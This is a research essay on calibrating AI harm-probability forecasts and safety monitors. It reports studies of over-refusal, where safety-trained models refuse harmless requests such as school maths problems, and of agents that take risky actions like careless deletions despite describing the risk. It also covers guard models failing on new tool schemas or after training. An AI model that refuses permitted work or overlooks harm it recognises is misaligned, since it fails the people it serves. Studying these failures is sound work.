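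Another option is to read the token probabilities of the stated number. Wang, Luo and colleagues let the model write "0." and then take the probability *P*(*d*) of each possible next digit *d*. Their score is the sum of *P*(*d*) × (*d*/10 + 0.05). If "0" has a probability of 90% and "1" has 10%, the score is 0.06. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, it is 0.051. The model would most likely write "0.0" in both cases, so the written number would not show this difference. But the score can never fall below 0.05, so a harm forecast would need rescaling or a second decimal.

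*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the same kind of distribution in training. It applies a Brier score to the probabilities of all the confidence tokens at once, which avoids the noise of sampling one value at a time. As with reinforcement learning, though, a model that almost never writes "2%" would at first be slow to learn to use it.

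## Whether training for caution distorts the estimates

Token probabilities and stated percentages usually come from a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and avoid risky actions. That training might make the model overstate the chance of harm. Or it might instead change only how the model acts on its estimates, which would be much better for an operator.

The two effects are easy to confuse because both lead to more stopped actions. In the earlier example of a payment that could lose $100,000, where stopping costs $50, an agent is right to stop at a harm probability of 2%. It should still report 2%, because the threshold already includes the costs and raising the probability for caution would count them twice. Reporting 29% would not change the result for this payment. But if the agent also reports 29% instead of 2% for a mistake that costs $200 to fix, where the threshold is 25%,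 it stops the action and the operator pays $50 to avoid an expected loss of $4.

### Rewards that count missed harm more heavily

A forecaster learns to say 29% for a 2% risk if its developer multiplies the Brier penalty by 20 whenever harm happens. Developers have an obvious reason to do something like this, because a missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm. If the weight is *L*, the true probability *p* and the stated probability *q*, the expected loss is

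*Lp*(1−*q*)² + (1−*p*)*q*².

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives *Lp*(1−*q*) = (1−*p*)*q*, so the best report is

*q* = *Lp* / (*Lp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.02 and *L* = 20, *q* is 0.4/1.38, or 0.29. The odds *q*/(1−*q*) equal *L* times the true odds, so the weight adds ln *L* (about 3.0 here) to the log-odds of every forecast. Platt scaling's intercept can subtract the same amount. An operator who doesn't subtract it and applies a 5% threshold will stop every call with a true risk above 0.26%.

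The result holds for the log loss and every other proper scoring rule. Weighting harmful cases by *L* has the same effect on the average loss as collecting *L* times as many of them, so it causes the same kind of error as training on balanced classes. The weighting doesn't change how the calls rank by estimated probability of harm.

The absolute difference behaves very differently. With the same weight, the expected loss is

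*Lp*(1−*q*) + (1−*p*)*q* = *Lp* + *q*(1 − *p* − *Lp*).

This is a straight line in *q*, so the best report is always 0 or 1. The best report switches from 0 to 1 where the slope changes sign, at *p* = 1/(*L*+1), which is 1/21 for *L* = 20.

| True risk | Best report, weighted Brier | After subtracting ln 20 | Best report, weighted absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
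| 4% | 45% | 4% | 0% |
| 6% | 56% | 6% | 100% |
| 18% | 81% | 18% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 100% |

If the forecaster reports the same number for harm probabilities of 6% and 50%, no rescaling can separate them. The absolute-error report is in effect a decision to run or stop, based on the relative weights that the developer fixed during training for wrongly running and wrongly stopping. An operator who weighs those mistakes differently can't recover the probability from the report.

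Tan and colleagues point out that one published method sets the reward to the negative absolute difference between a model's stated confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy. The best report is then the median of the smoothed values. Smoothing helps when the event is common, because this median is near the true rate, but it helps much less when harm is rare. If a developer averages 16 replays of an action with a 2% risk, 72% of the averages are zero, so the median is also zero.

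A reward can favor caution without changing which harm probability is best to report. Tan and colleagues prove this for confidence in answers, and the argument carries over to harm. Suppose we offer the forecaster a series of bets that an action will do no harm. The bet at level *t* gains 1 point if the action is harmless and loses *t*/(1−*t*) points if it does harm. At *t* = 95%, one harmful action loses as many points as 19 harmless ones gain. A bet is worth taking only if the chance of no harm, 1−*p*, is above *t*.

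Stating *q* means taking every bet with *t* below 1−*q*, so the expected total is highest at *q* = *p*, whatever stake the developer attaches to each bet. The developer can therefore put most of the stakes on bets with *t* between 95% and 99.95%, which penalizes errors about risks between 0.05% and 5% more heavily, and the agent still does best by stating *p*. An agent that controls the outcome also receives more reward as harm becomes less likely.

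### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

The formulas assume that the reported probability depends only on the true risk. But a model can also learn to react to wording, so that "kill" or "delete" raises its estimate whether or not the command is dangerous. Because this shifts the log-odds of only some calls, adjusting a single intercept can't correct it.

Suppose every call has a 2% risk, and half of the calls contain a word that multiplies the stated odds by 20. Adjusting the intercept to make the average correct leaves the stated risk at 3.8% for those calls and 0.2% for the others. An operator with a threshold between those values would stop half of the calls, even though they are no riskier than the rest. A separate intercept for calls with the word would solve the problem, but the operator would have to know which word it is.

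The experiments on learned cues concern refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but rejection rates for harmless requests that sounded harmful exceeded 20%.

In the early and middle parts of training, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a total probability of up to about 10% to a fixed list of refusals for the request "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms". This is a single prompt on a small model, so the figure illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate how common it is.

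Lu and colleagues explain the spread of refusals through gradients, the directions in which a training example changes a model's weights. Training a model to refuse one request also makes it more likely to refuse others, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. In a test with 25 prompts of each kind, the gradients for harmful requests and for harmless requests that sound harmful stayed very similar throughout training, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them.

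The same mechanism should affect risk estimates as well as refusals. If a developer trained a monitor to answer "high risk" to dangerous commands, the probability of "high risk" should also rise for harmless commands with similar wording. Lu and colleagues reduced false refusals by first training the model to separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones internally. However, that training used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, also one of their five evaluation benchmarks.

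Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cues that prompt refusals by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". They call what remains a refusal trigger. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger in three steps, each further from the original wording.

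Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training on harmful requests alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples made up four-fifths of the training weight, it refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the most distant rewrites. Refusals fell as the wording moved away from the training data, although all the requests were harmless. In a Llama 2 model, wrongly refused requests also had activations closer to those of the triggers than accepted requests did.

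The Llama 3 model trained with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as its harmless examples refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, as measured by refusal keywords. When Xue and colleagues replaced those instructions with 248 examples made from the triggers, the figure fell to 1%. The model still refused 59% of the harmless requests in a harder benchmark, and the share of requests that got past it in one harmful set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

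A harm predictor trained on dangerous deletions and harmless web searches may learn only that deletions are dangerous. To learn which deletions are dangerous, it also needs examples of harmless deletions, preferably worded almost the same way as the dangerous ones.

### Refusing with and without the stock sentence

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) traces part of the problem to the form of the training answers. A typical answer to a harmful request opens with a stock sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the answers in the safety examples. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless requests come from XSTest and sound harmful, and the last column covers two sets of harmful requests.

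| Training answer to a harmful request | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% | 4% and 5% |

Training on reasons alone nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that the model answered. Safety fell slightly on one of the harmful sets. It was about the same on four benchmarks of attempts to trick the model, where harmful answers averaged 20% with reasons alone and 21% with the stock refusal first. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B, where the share of harmless requests answered rose from 49% to 75%.

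Kim and Kim's explanation is that the stock sentence is the same for every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce it from superficial features, whereas a reason depends on what complying with the request would do. If the same is true of harm forecasts, training a monitor to describe the possible damage before giving a number should produce fewer false alarms than training it on only the label "unsafe". None of these studies tested this.

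### From refusals to probabilities

Refusal rates are only indirect evidence about stated probabilities. A model that refuses too often may overstate the risk, or it may estimate the risk correctly and refuse anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* supports the second possibility. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for harmless requests that the model refused resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. They resembled the activations for refused requests only after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

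The same researchers also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. This changed the models' behaviour but hardly changed their internal harmfulness signal. If safety training works similarly, much of its effect could be on the decision to refuse, leaving the model's estimate of harm usable. An operator could then ask for the risk in a separate query, where refusing isn't an option.

Caution alone also doesn't explain the differences between models. If all models ranked requests equally well and differed only in caution, those that refused more harmless requests would answer fewer harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests on one benchmark and still complied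 with 11.7% of harmful ones, while the corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.2%.

With only 21 models, the true correlation could be from about −0.46 to 0.41, and the two judge models often disagreed about which answers were harmful. Still, a difference in caution alone cannot explain so large a contrast between Airavata and Qwen. Airavata is worse at telling the requests apart, and adjusting the intercept would not correct that.

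### Training that rewards confidence

Other parts of a model's training push towards certainty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached either a high confidence rating (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to identical answers. The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, even for answers that people had rejected.

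The language models showed the same effect. After training with such a reward, they gave ratings at the top of the scale much more often. Their accuracy on six sets of questions generally rose, but their calibration error also rose and their AUROC fell. The fall in AUROC is more serious because recalibration can't reverse it.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model to prefer high confidence for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. In one test on mathematics, this reduced a Llama model's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points. The other adjusts the reward directly. If *r* is the score of the answer without its confidence rating, *m* the running average of such scores and *s* the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the new reward is

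*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

This reduced overconfidence in their experiments, but it has the same flaw as the absolute-error loss. The reward is linear in *s*, so the best confidence is 1 for any answer that the model predicts will score above average and 0 for any other. The formula would therefore be a bad target for a harm probability, though it works well for limiting overconfidence during a short training run.

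Reward models newer than those of 2024 still show the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when an expression of doubt preceded it. Putting the doubt before the right answer instead lowered their accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

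Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They found the direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct answers higher than hedged ones where they had ranked the right answer first, and lower where they had not, as one would want from a grader of forecasts.

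Researchers disagree about which stage of training worsens calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, made calibration significantly worse, and that later training on human feedback did little further damage. A recent review, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), attributes the problem to both stages. It also cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. An agent that rates its own commands could well understate their risk for the same reason. This is a reason to present the command to the model as someone else's proposal.

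The discussion so far concerns confidence that an answer is right. When the estimate is a probability of harm, a push towards certainty can raise or lower it. If the estimate is below 50%, as it should be for most actions, the push lowers it, so a 2% risk moves towards zero. Training for caution raises it. The push towards certainty multiplies the log-odds and caution adds to them, so the two effects don't cancel in general. Suppose training doubles the log-odds and then adds 3.0. A true risk of 18% becomes 49%, which is too high, and a true risk of 0.22% becomes about 0.01%, which is too low. Platt scaling can correct both errors.

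### Agents that miss a risk they can describe

The evidence from agents points more towards missed risks than exaggerated ones. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (the work of Tang, Li and colleagues) built three tests from the same 328 risky trajectories, which came from a simulator of tool use:

1. In the knowledge test, the model reads an abstract description, such as an agent that freed disk space by deleting files "without verifying their importance", and says whether it is risky. Every model passed more than 98% of the time.
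2. In the identification test, the model reads the actual trajectory and answers the same question. Pass rates were between 60.3% and 88.4%, with an average of 78.2%.
3. In the execution test, the model takes over just before the risky action. It passed only if a judge model gave its next actions the top safety score. Pass rates were between 4.8% and 25.6%.

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. But the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in the more capable models tested, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had it too.

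The drop from the first test to the second looks like underestimation. An agent that recognises the danger of careless deletion in general may rate a particular `rm` command as safe because nothing in the trajectory looks careless. But every case in these tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two perfectly. Without harmless cases, the results don't distinguish a model with a high threshold for saying "yes" from one that can't tell risky cases from harmless ones. The abstract description also makes the risk easier to recognise, since "without verifying their importance" already states the mistake.

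The drop from the second test to the third mostly reflects how the agents act. Adding safety instructions to the prompt raised GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test from 9.1% to 53.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 18.3% to 55.2%. The instructions probably led the agents to give risk more weight relative to finishing the task, or to consider it at all, since a few sentences are unlikely to have taught them new facts about it.

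These results make it unlikely that safety training has generally inflated agents' estimates. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training took place mainly in conversations, where it made models sensitive to alarming requests, and that it transferred poorly to long sequences of ordinary-looking tool calls. This explanation fits the results better. If so, the same model could overstate the risk of killing a frozen process and understate the risk of a routine synchronisation that overwrites somebody's files.

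### Forecasts before and after tuning

Two lines of work compare forecasts from tuned and untuned versions of a model, although neither includes forecasts of harm. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave models ten facts about a person from US census data and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000. The facts don't determine the answer, so a good forecast must be uncertain, as a harm forecast must.

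They tested eight base models and the instruction-tuned version of each. When they took scores from the token probabilities for a multiple-choice question, the base models' scores clustered around 50%, while the tuned models' scores were often near 0 or 100%. Tuning raised the ECE in six of the eight pairs and didn't lower the AUROC in any. Llama 3 70B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.86 in both versions, but its ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.27. In these cases, tuning made the probabilities less accurate without making the ranking worse, so an operator can correct them by recalibrating.

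Cruz and colleagues also conclude that tuning improves the calibration of stated probabilities, but on the income question it did so in only four of the eight pairs. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.16, for instance, while Gemma 7B's rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Instruction tuning covers far more than caution, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of safety training.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) come closer in *AI as Decision-Maker*, a finance study. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on examples of harmless, helpful or honest behaviour, or on all three. They then offered it $10 to invest in a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake, an average gain of 15.5 cents per dollar. The original model invested $5.65, and the version tuned on all three invested $1.05. When offered $100, the original invested $58.75 and the tuned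 version invested nothing.

The prompt gave the odds, so this is a change in willingness to act. The study also tested the models' forecasts by having them read companies' earnings calls and score how much the companies would invest. In the earlier version of the paper, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), the average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 after tuning for harmlessness and 0.001 after tuning for all three qualities.

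These scores resemble the two weighted losses, although they aren't probabilities. Tuning for harmlessness cut the average score by more than half but improved how well the scores predicted companies' actual investment. A regression fits its own scale, so a uniform drop in the scores doesn't affect how well they predict. The version with all three kinds of tuning gave scores so close to zero that they no longer predicted investment on their own, although they did when combined with a measure of the calls' ethical content.

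Training for caution may not fully explain the model's aversion to risk, since tuning for helpfulness or honesty alone also increased it. In an investment task, the fully tuned model gave nearly the same answers whether the prompt told it to love risk or to avoid it (3.92 and 3.61 on a scale of 10). This could reflect a lasting preference for safety, as Ouyang and colleagues argue, or fine-tuning may have made the model less responsive to instructions.

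### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well a model's harm probabilities are calibrated before and after safety training. Models close to what this comparison needs already exist. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained four models to act safely as agents and then trained them again to be helpful. The first round made them much safer, and 84% of that gain remained after the second. Researchers could ask each model for harm probabilities before safety training, after it, and after helpfulness training.

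All versions should judge the same recorded actions, because a cautious version acting for itself would face different situations. To determine the outcomes, the actions should be run in an isolated copy of the environment and a program should check for damage. If a judge model labeled the outcomes instead, its false alarms could make a version look well calibrated when it isn't. Another version of each model, fine-tuned on the same amount of neutral data, would show how much of any change comes from fine-tuning in general.

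For each version, the researchers would fit Platt scaling to both token probabilities and stated percentages. A change in the fitted intercept would point to a general change in caution, and a change in the slope to a change in certainty. A lower AUROC, or a worse Brier score after rescaling, would mean the training had destroyed information.

The test set could contain a larger share of harmful actions than occurs in practice, because this shifts the fitted intercept of every version by the same amount and leaves the differences between versions unchanged. A few hundred harmful actions and as many harmless ones should be enough to detect a change in the odds much smaller than the factor of 20 in the example.

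The set should also include pairs that separate wording from danger, such as a forced deletion of temporary files and a polite "tidy up" that removes the only copy of the accounts. If safety training raises the estimate for the first but not the second, the model has learned to respond to alarming wording rather than danger. I expect some of this, given how refusals spread to harmless requests, along with a shift in the scale of the estimates that recalibration removes.

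## Whether calibration survives new tools and environments

An operator fits a slope and an intercept on one set of cases and applies them to others. A month later, the agent may have a new payment tool, model version or customer. Whether the old slope and intercept still work depends on what has changed.

*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers to new data, gives the usual names for three such changes. In prior probability shift, harm becomes rarer or more common, but harmful actions look the same as before, and so do harmless ones. In covariate shift, the agent meets a different mix of situations, but each carries the same risk as before. In concept shift, the risk in the same situation changes. For example, a delete command that used to move files to a recycle bin may now erase them.

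### Correcting for a new base rate

If only the base rate changes, there is an exact correction. Let *s* be the score of an action and π the base rate. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, gives

odds of harm given *s* = [P(*s* | harm) / P(*s* | no harm)] × π/(1−π).

The fraction in brackets describes how the score behaves on harmful and harmless actions. If it is the same in both places, only the last factor changes. Taking logarithms and subtracting the old equation from the new one gives

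new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π₁/(1−π₁)) − ln(π₀/(1−π₀)),

where π₀ is the old base rate and π₁ the new one.

Suppose an operator calibrated a monitor on a benchmark where half of the actions were harmful, and now uses it in a setting where 1% are. A score of 0.60 on the benchmark means odds of 1.5. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1 to 1/99, so the corrected odds are 1.5/99, a probability of about 1.5%. To reach a 5% threshold after correction, an action now needs an original score of 0.84. The correction subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds of every action. For the NEXUS monitor, calibrated where 80% of plans were unsafe, it would subtract 6.0 at the same 1% rate.

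The correction keeps any error that was already in the score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same formula and points out that an error in the log-odds is the same size under both base rates. If the benchmark score of 0.60 should have been 0.48, the corrected 1.5% should be 0.9%. The gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 0.6, which makes the ECE look very good, but the operator still overstates the expected loss by about 62%.

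The operator also needs the new base rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that estimated rates can work almost as well as the true ones, in an artificial example where the label-shift assumption holds. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses estimating the rate from new, unlabelled cases, which would be very useful for estimating rates of harm.

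This is difficult when harm is rare. In the 1,000-call example, 90% of the harmful calls and 8.4% of the harmless ones get the high score, so 10% of all calls do. Without labels, a rise in that share to 10.8% could mean either that harm increased from 2% to 3%, or that harm stayed at 2% and 9.2% of harmless calls now get the high score.

### When one constant is not enough

The other two changes violate the assumption behind the formula. For example, the 900 low-scoring calls, two of which did harm, might have been 880 lookups with no risk and 20 payments with a 10% risk each. The harm rate at that score was 0.22%. If the agent moves to a job where half of the low-scoring calls are payments, the harm rate at that score rises to 5%, although no payment has become riskier. A score that distinguished payments from lookups would stay calibrated after the move.

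A change in a tool is harder to correct. Suppose every call has a 1% risk and the monitor estimates it correctly. Then the delete command stops using the recycle bin, and the risk of deletions, which are a tenth of all calls, rises to 20%. This raises the overall base rate to 2.9%. The formula raises the estimate for every call to 2.9%, which makes the average correct. But if the operator blocks only calls above 5%, every deletion still runs, and the estimates for all other calls are about three times too high. The operator needs a separate intercept for deletions, or a monitor that has information about what the tool does.

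### A predictor applied to new agents

In September, Cao (2026) tested how reliable early predictions of task success are when the agent changes but the tasks do not. The paper, *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, used 4,989 recorded runs in which ten models attempted the same 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

The predictor follows the design of *EarlyEval*. It reads the actions and tool feedback so far and estimates the chance that the run will succeed and the chance that it will fail. When either estimate passes 95%, it predicts that outcome and the run can stop. Cao trained and calibrated the predictor on nine agents, applied it to the tenth, and compared its average confidence when stopping with the share of predictions that came true. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence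 was than that share.

| Prediction | All agents together | After base-rate correction | Worst agent after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.9 | 1.7 | 14.2 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Failure | 10.6 | 4.2 | 11.1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |

The correction applies the formula above using each new agent's true success rate. An operator wouldn't know that rate in advance, so Cao uses the correction only to see how much of the error the base rate explains. It removes more than half of the error for failure predictions and very little for success predictions. Nearly all of the reduction for failure predictions comes from one agent, Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs all counted as successes. The predictor had forecast failure for 25 of those runs, with about 96% confidence. Without these 25, the error for failure predictions would have been about 4.2 points before any correction. The last column leaves out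 Gemini 3 Pro because the formula has no finite answer when every run succeeds.

In a second test, Cao left out two agents at a time and applied the same predictor to both, so that differences in the predictor's training could not explain differences between the agents. Across pairs, the median difference in corrected error was 1.8 points for success predictions and 3.9 for failure predictions, both below the 5 points that Cao had set in advance as the threshold for a broad problem. Most agents were fairly similar, with two exceptions. Success predictions for GPT-5 mini were about 14 points too confident in all nine of its usable pairings, and failure predictions for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 11 points too confident in all eight of its usable pairings.

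Before the correction, the predictor gave GPT-5 mini's runs an average 97% chance of success, but 78% succeeded. Raising the stopping threshold from 90% to 97.5% increased the error after correction from 11 points to 17. An operator who raises the threshold because they doubt a new agent may therefore get less reliable predictions.

All the clear results come from this one benchmark. Cao repeated the procedure on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with 29 agents. The predictor made no success predictions for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6 it made 45 failure predictions, and the error could have been anywhere from −11 to +26 points. Cao also trained a new predictor for TerminalBench, so neither half of the audit shows how a fitted predictor performs on different tasks.

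### Search engines and code interpreters

An agent's confidence can depend on the kind of tool it uses. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools it was prompted to use, and with tools it was trained to use through reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

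| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers. A code interpreter made it less confident in them, but it was still very overconfident, at 87%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ because a program with a mistake often stops with an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. This explanation is plausible, but the search questions were about general knowledge and the code questions were about mathematics, so the subject could account for some of the difference.

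If the explanation is right, many tools that can do harm probably resemble search. A delete command reports success even if somebody needed the file, and a payment service confirms a transfer even if it went to the wrong account.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward that adds a margin to RLCR, the reward for correctness and calibration that Damani and colleagues introduced. An answer with stated confidence *q* earns

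1 + β₁(1 − (1−*q*)²) if it is right, and −β₂*q*² if it is wrong.

A right answer therefore always earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when stated with 0% confidence.

When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the expected reward for a model that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right is *p* + β*p*², compared with *p*² under RLCR. On a question with *p* = 10%, the expected reward for attempting an answer is therefore at least 0.10 instead of 0.01. This could explain why, in these experiments, RLCR lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on NQ from 43.1% to 22.3%, while the new reward raised it to 45.5%. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting odds of β₁/β₂ times the true odds, the same kind of distortion that a weighted Brier penalty causes.

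The agents trained on NQ and HotpotQA with a stored copy of Wikipedia. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of questions they had not trained on, the new reward cut the ECE from 0.61 to 0.19 for the smallest model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised the AUROC for all three models tested. The comparison with temperature scaling is unfair because Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it.

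They then replaced the stored encyclopedia with a commercial web search service and asked the same questions. The agents trained with the new reward remained better calibrated than the ordinary agents and were about as accurate. This is evidence that calibration can survive a noisier version of a tool. But the web search also made all the agents right far more often, which by itself reduces overconfidence.

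Xuan and colleagues also trained a separate agent for mathematics, with a code interpreter and the same reward. Its calibration improved, but the error remained large, especially on the hardest problems. The reward therefore works in a second setting, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent calibrated on search stays calibrated on mathematics. The TextWorld result in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* doesn't show transfer either, because it came from fresh training in that environment. *CALIBER* (2026) did test a trained model on new subjects. Training on mathematics improved its calibration on science and trivia questions, though clear errors remained.

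### Ranking, scale or neither

The most detailed transfer results come from Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), estimates the chance that a finished run has succeeded from the token probabilities the agent produced along the way. It reduces them to 48 features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes from one step to the next.
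- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how unstable the probabilities are within a step.
- 5 describe the number and length of the steps.

A logistic regression turns the features into a probability, *q* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where *x* holds the features and *w* their fitted weights. One version keeps all 48 features. The reduced version penalises the weights so that most become zero, and on average it kept between 5 and 23 features, depending on the task. The model is deliberately simple because each task supplied at most 500 labelled runs. With 100 to 400 training runs, HTC had lower and much steadier errors than neural networks given the raw probabilities.

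On tasks like those it was fitted on, HTC usually ranked runs better than the agent's own token probabilities did. Its largest calibration gain was on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions, where its ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.436 for temperature-scaled token probabilities. Platt scaling would have been a fairer baseline, because temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5 and so was bound to fail on questions the agent nearly always gets wrong.

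The researchers then fitted the reduced version on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another. In each cell below, the first number comes from a version fitted on the new questions and the second comes from the transferred version.

| Fitted on → used on | AUROC, refitted / transferred | ECE, refitted / transferred |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.729 / 0.732 | 0.082 / 0.070 |
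| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.665 / 0.689 | 0.055 / 0.028 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.644 / 0.645 | 0.031 / 0.504 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.706 / 0.629 | 0.102 / 0.304 |

The method's ranking and scale both carried over from SimpleQA to HotpotQA, two sets of factual questions that the agent answers by searching. From MMLU-Pro to HLE, the ranking carried over fully, but the scale was badly off. A large part of this error probably comes from the change in base rate, because the agent solves most MMLU-Pro questions and few HLE ones. The reverse transfer is consistent with this explanation: a version fitted on HLE and used on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of 0.69. From SimpleQA to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both ranking and scale became less accurate, and changing the intercept cannot restore the ranking.

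Fitting HTC on several tasks together lowered its calibration error on a new one. A version fitted on seven sets of questions had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, which has longer tasks with several tools, compared with 0.142 for a version fitted on GAIA itself. The researchers call the first result the best calibration, but the version fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score, which also counts ranking (0.233 against 0.245). Always answering 50% would give 0.25. HTC also improved on the baselines in a second agent framework, OAgents, but the researchers don't describe fitting it in one framework and using it in the other.

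Ranking can also fail when only the agent's training changes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted confidence estimators on a model and applied them to the same model after reinforcement learning with tools. HTC's AUROC for correct answers fell from 0.765 to 0.675. An estimator based on the model's internal activations fell from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. A simpler method, which checks whether the agent has gathered enough information to answer, rose from 0.627 to 0.689.

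Agreement among repeated answers still predicted correctness after the training, with AUROCs of around 0.7 to 0.8. Ren and colleagues use this agreement to adjust the old estimator without new labels. Agreement is less helpful for predicting harm, because an agent can propose the same destructive command every time.

Studies of safety monitors show a similar pattern. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard model's verdict on a text was right, and tested them on entirely held-out datasets. Even when the predicted probabilities had become inaccurate, they often still ranked verdicts usefully. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold gave no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, but 15 on another 192 with new templates and formats, and 69 for a second model. Applying a correction to new data can even be worse than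 applying none. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a correction of token probabilities that did well on its own data but worse than the raw probabilities on other mathematics problems.

Risk rankings tend to hold up better in new settings than the scale of the probabilities. This is convenient because correcting the scale takes fewer labels than correcting the ranking. *VLAConf* (2026), a study of robots, refitted Platt scaling for each new set of conditions, and its confidence scores remained useful when lighting, layouts and camera positions changed. A few failures with very high confidence scores still raised its log loss substantially.

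### Pairs that differ only in the tool's description

None of these studies isolates a change in a tool. An experiment in *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) comes closest. It tests tool schemas, the descriptions that give a model a tool's name and inputs, using 180 pairs of trajectories from the TraceSafe benchmark. The trajectories in each pair have identical messages and final actions, and differ only in the schema of the tool that the agent calls.

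In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with a user's name and password. The safe version of the schema names the two inputs "username" and "password" and describes them. The unsafe version names them "u" and "p" without descriptions, so nothing shows which one should receive the password.

Jiao and Anderson had three guard models score both trajectories in each pair and checked which trajectory got the higher "unsafe" score. All three did no better than chance. On pairs where one trajectory contained openly harmful content, the same guards ranked more than 70% correctly.

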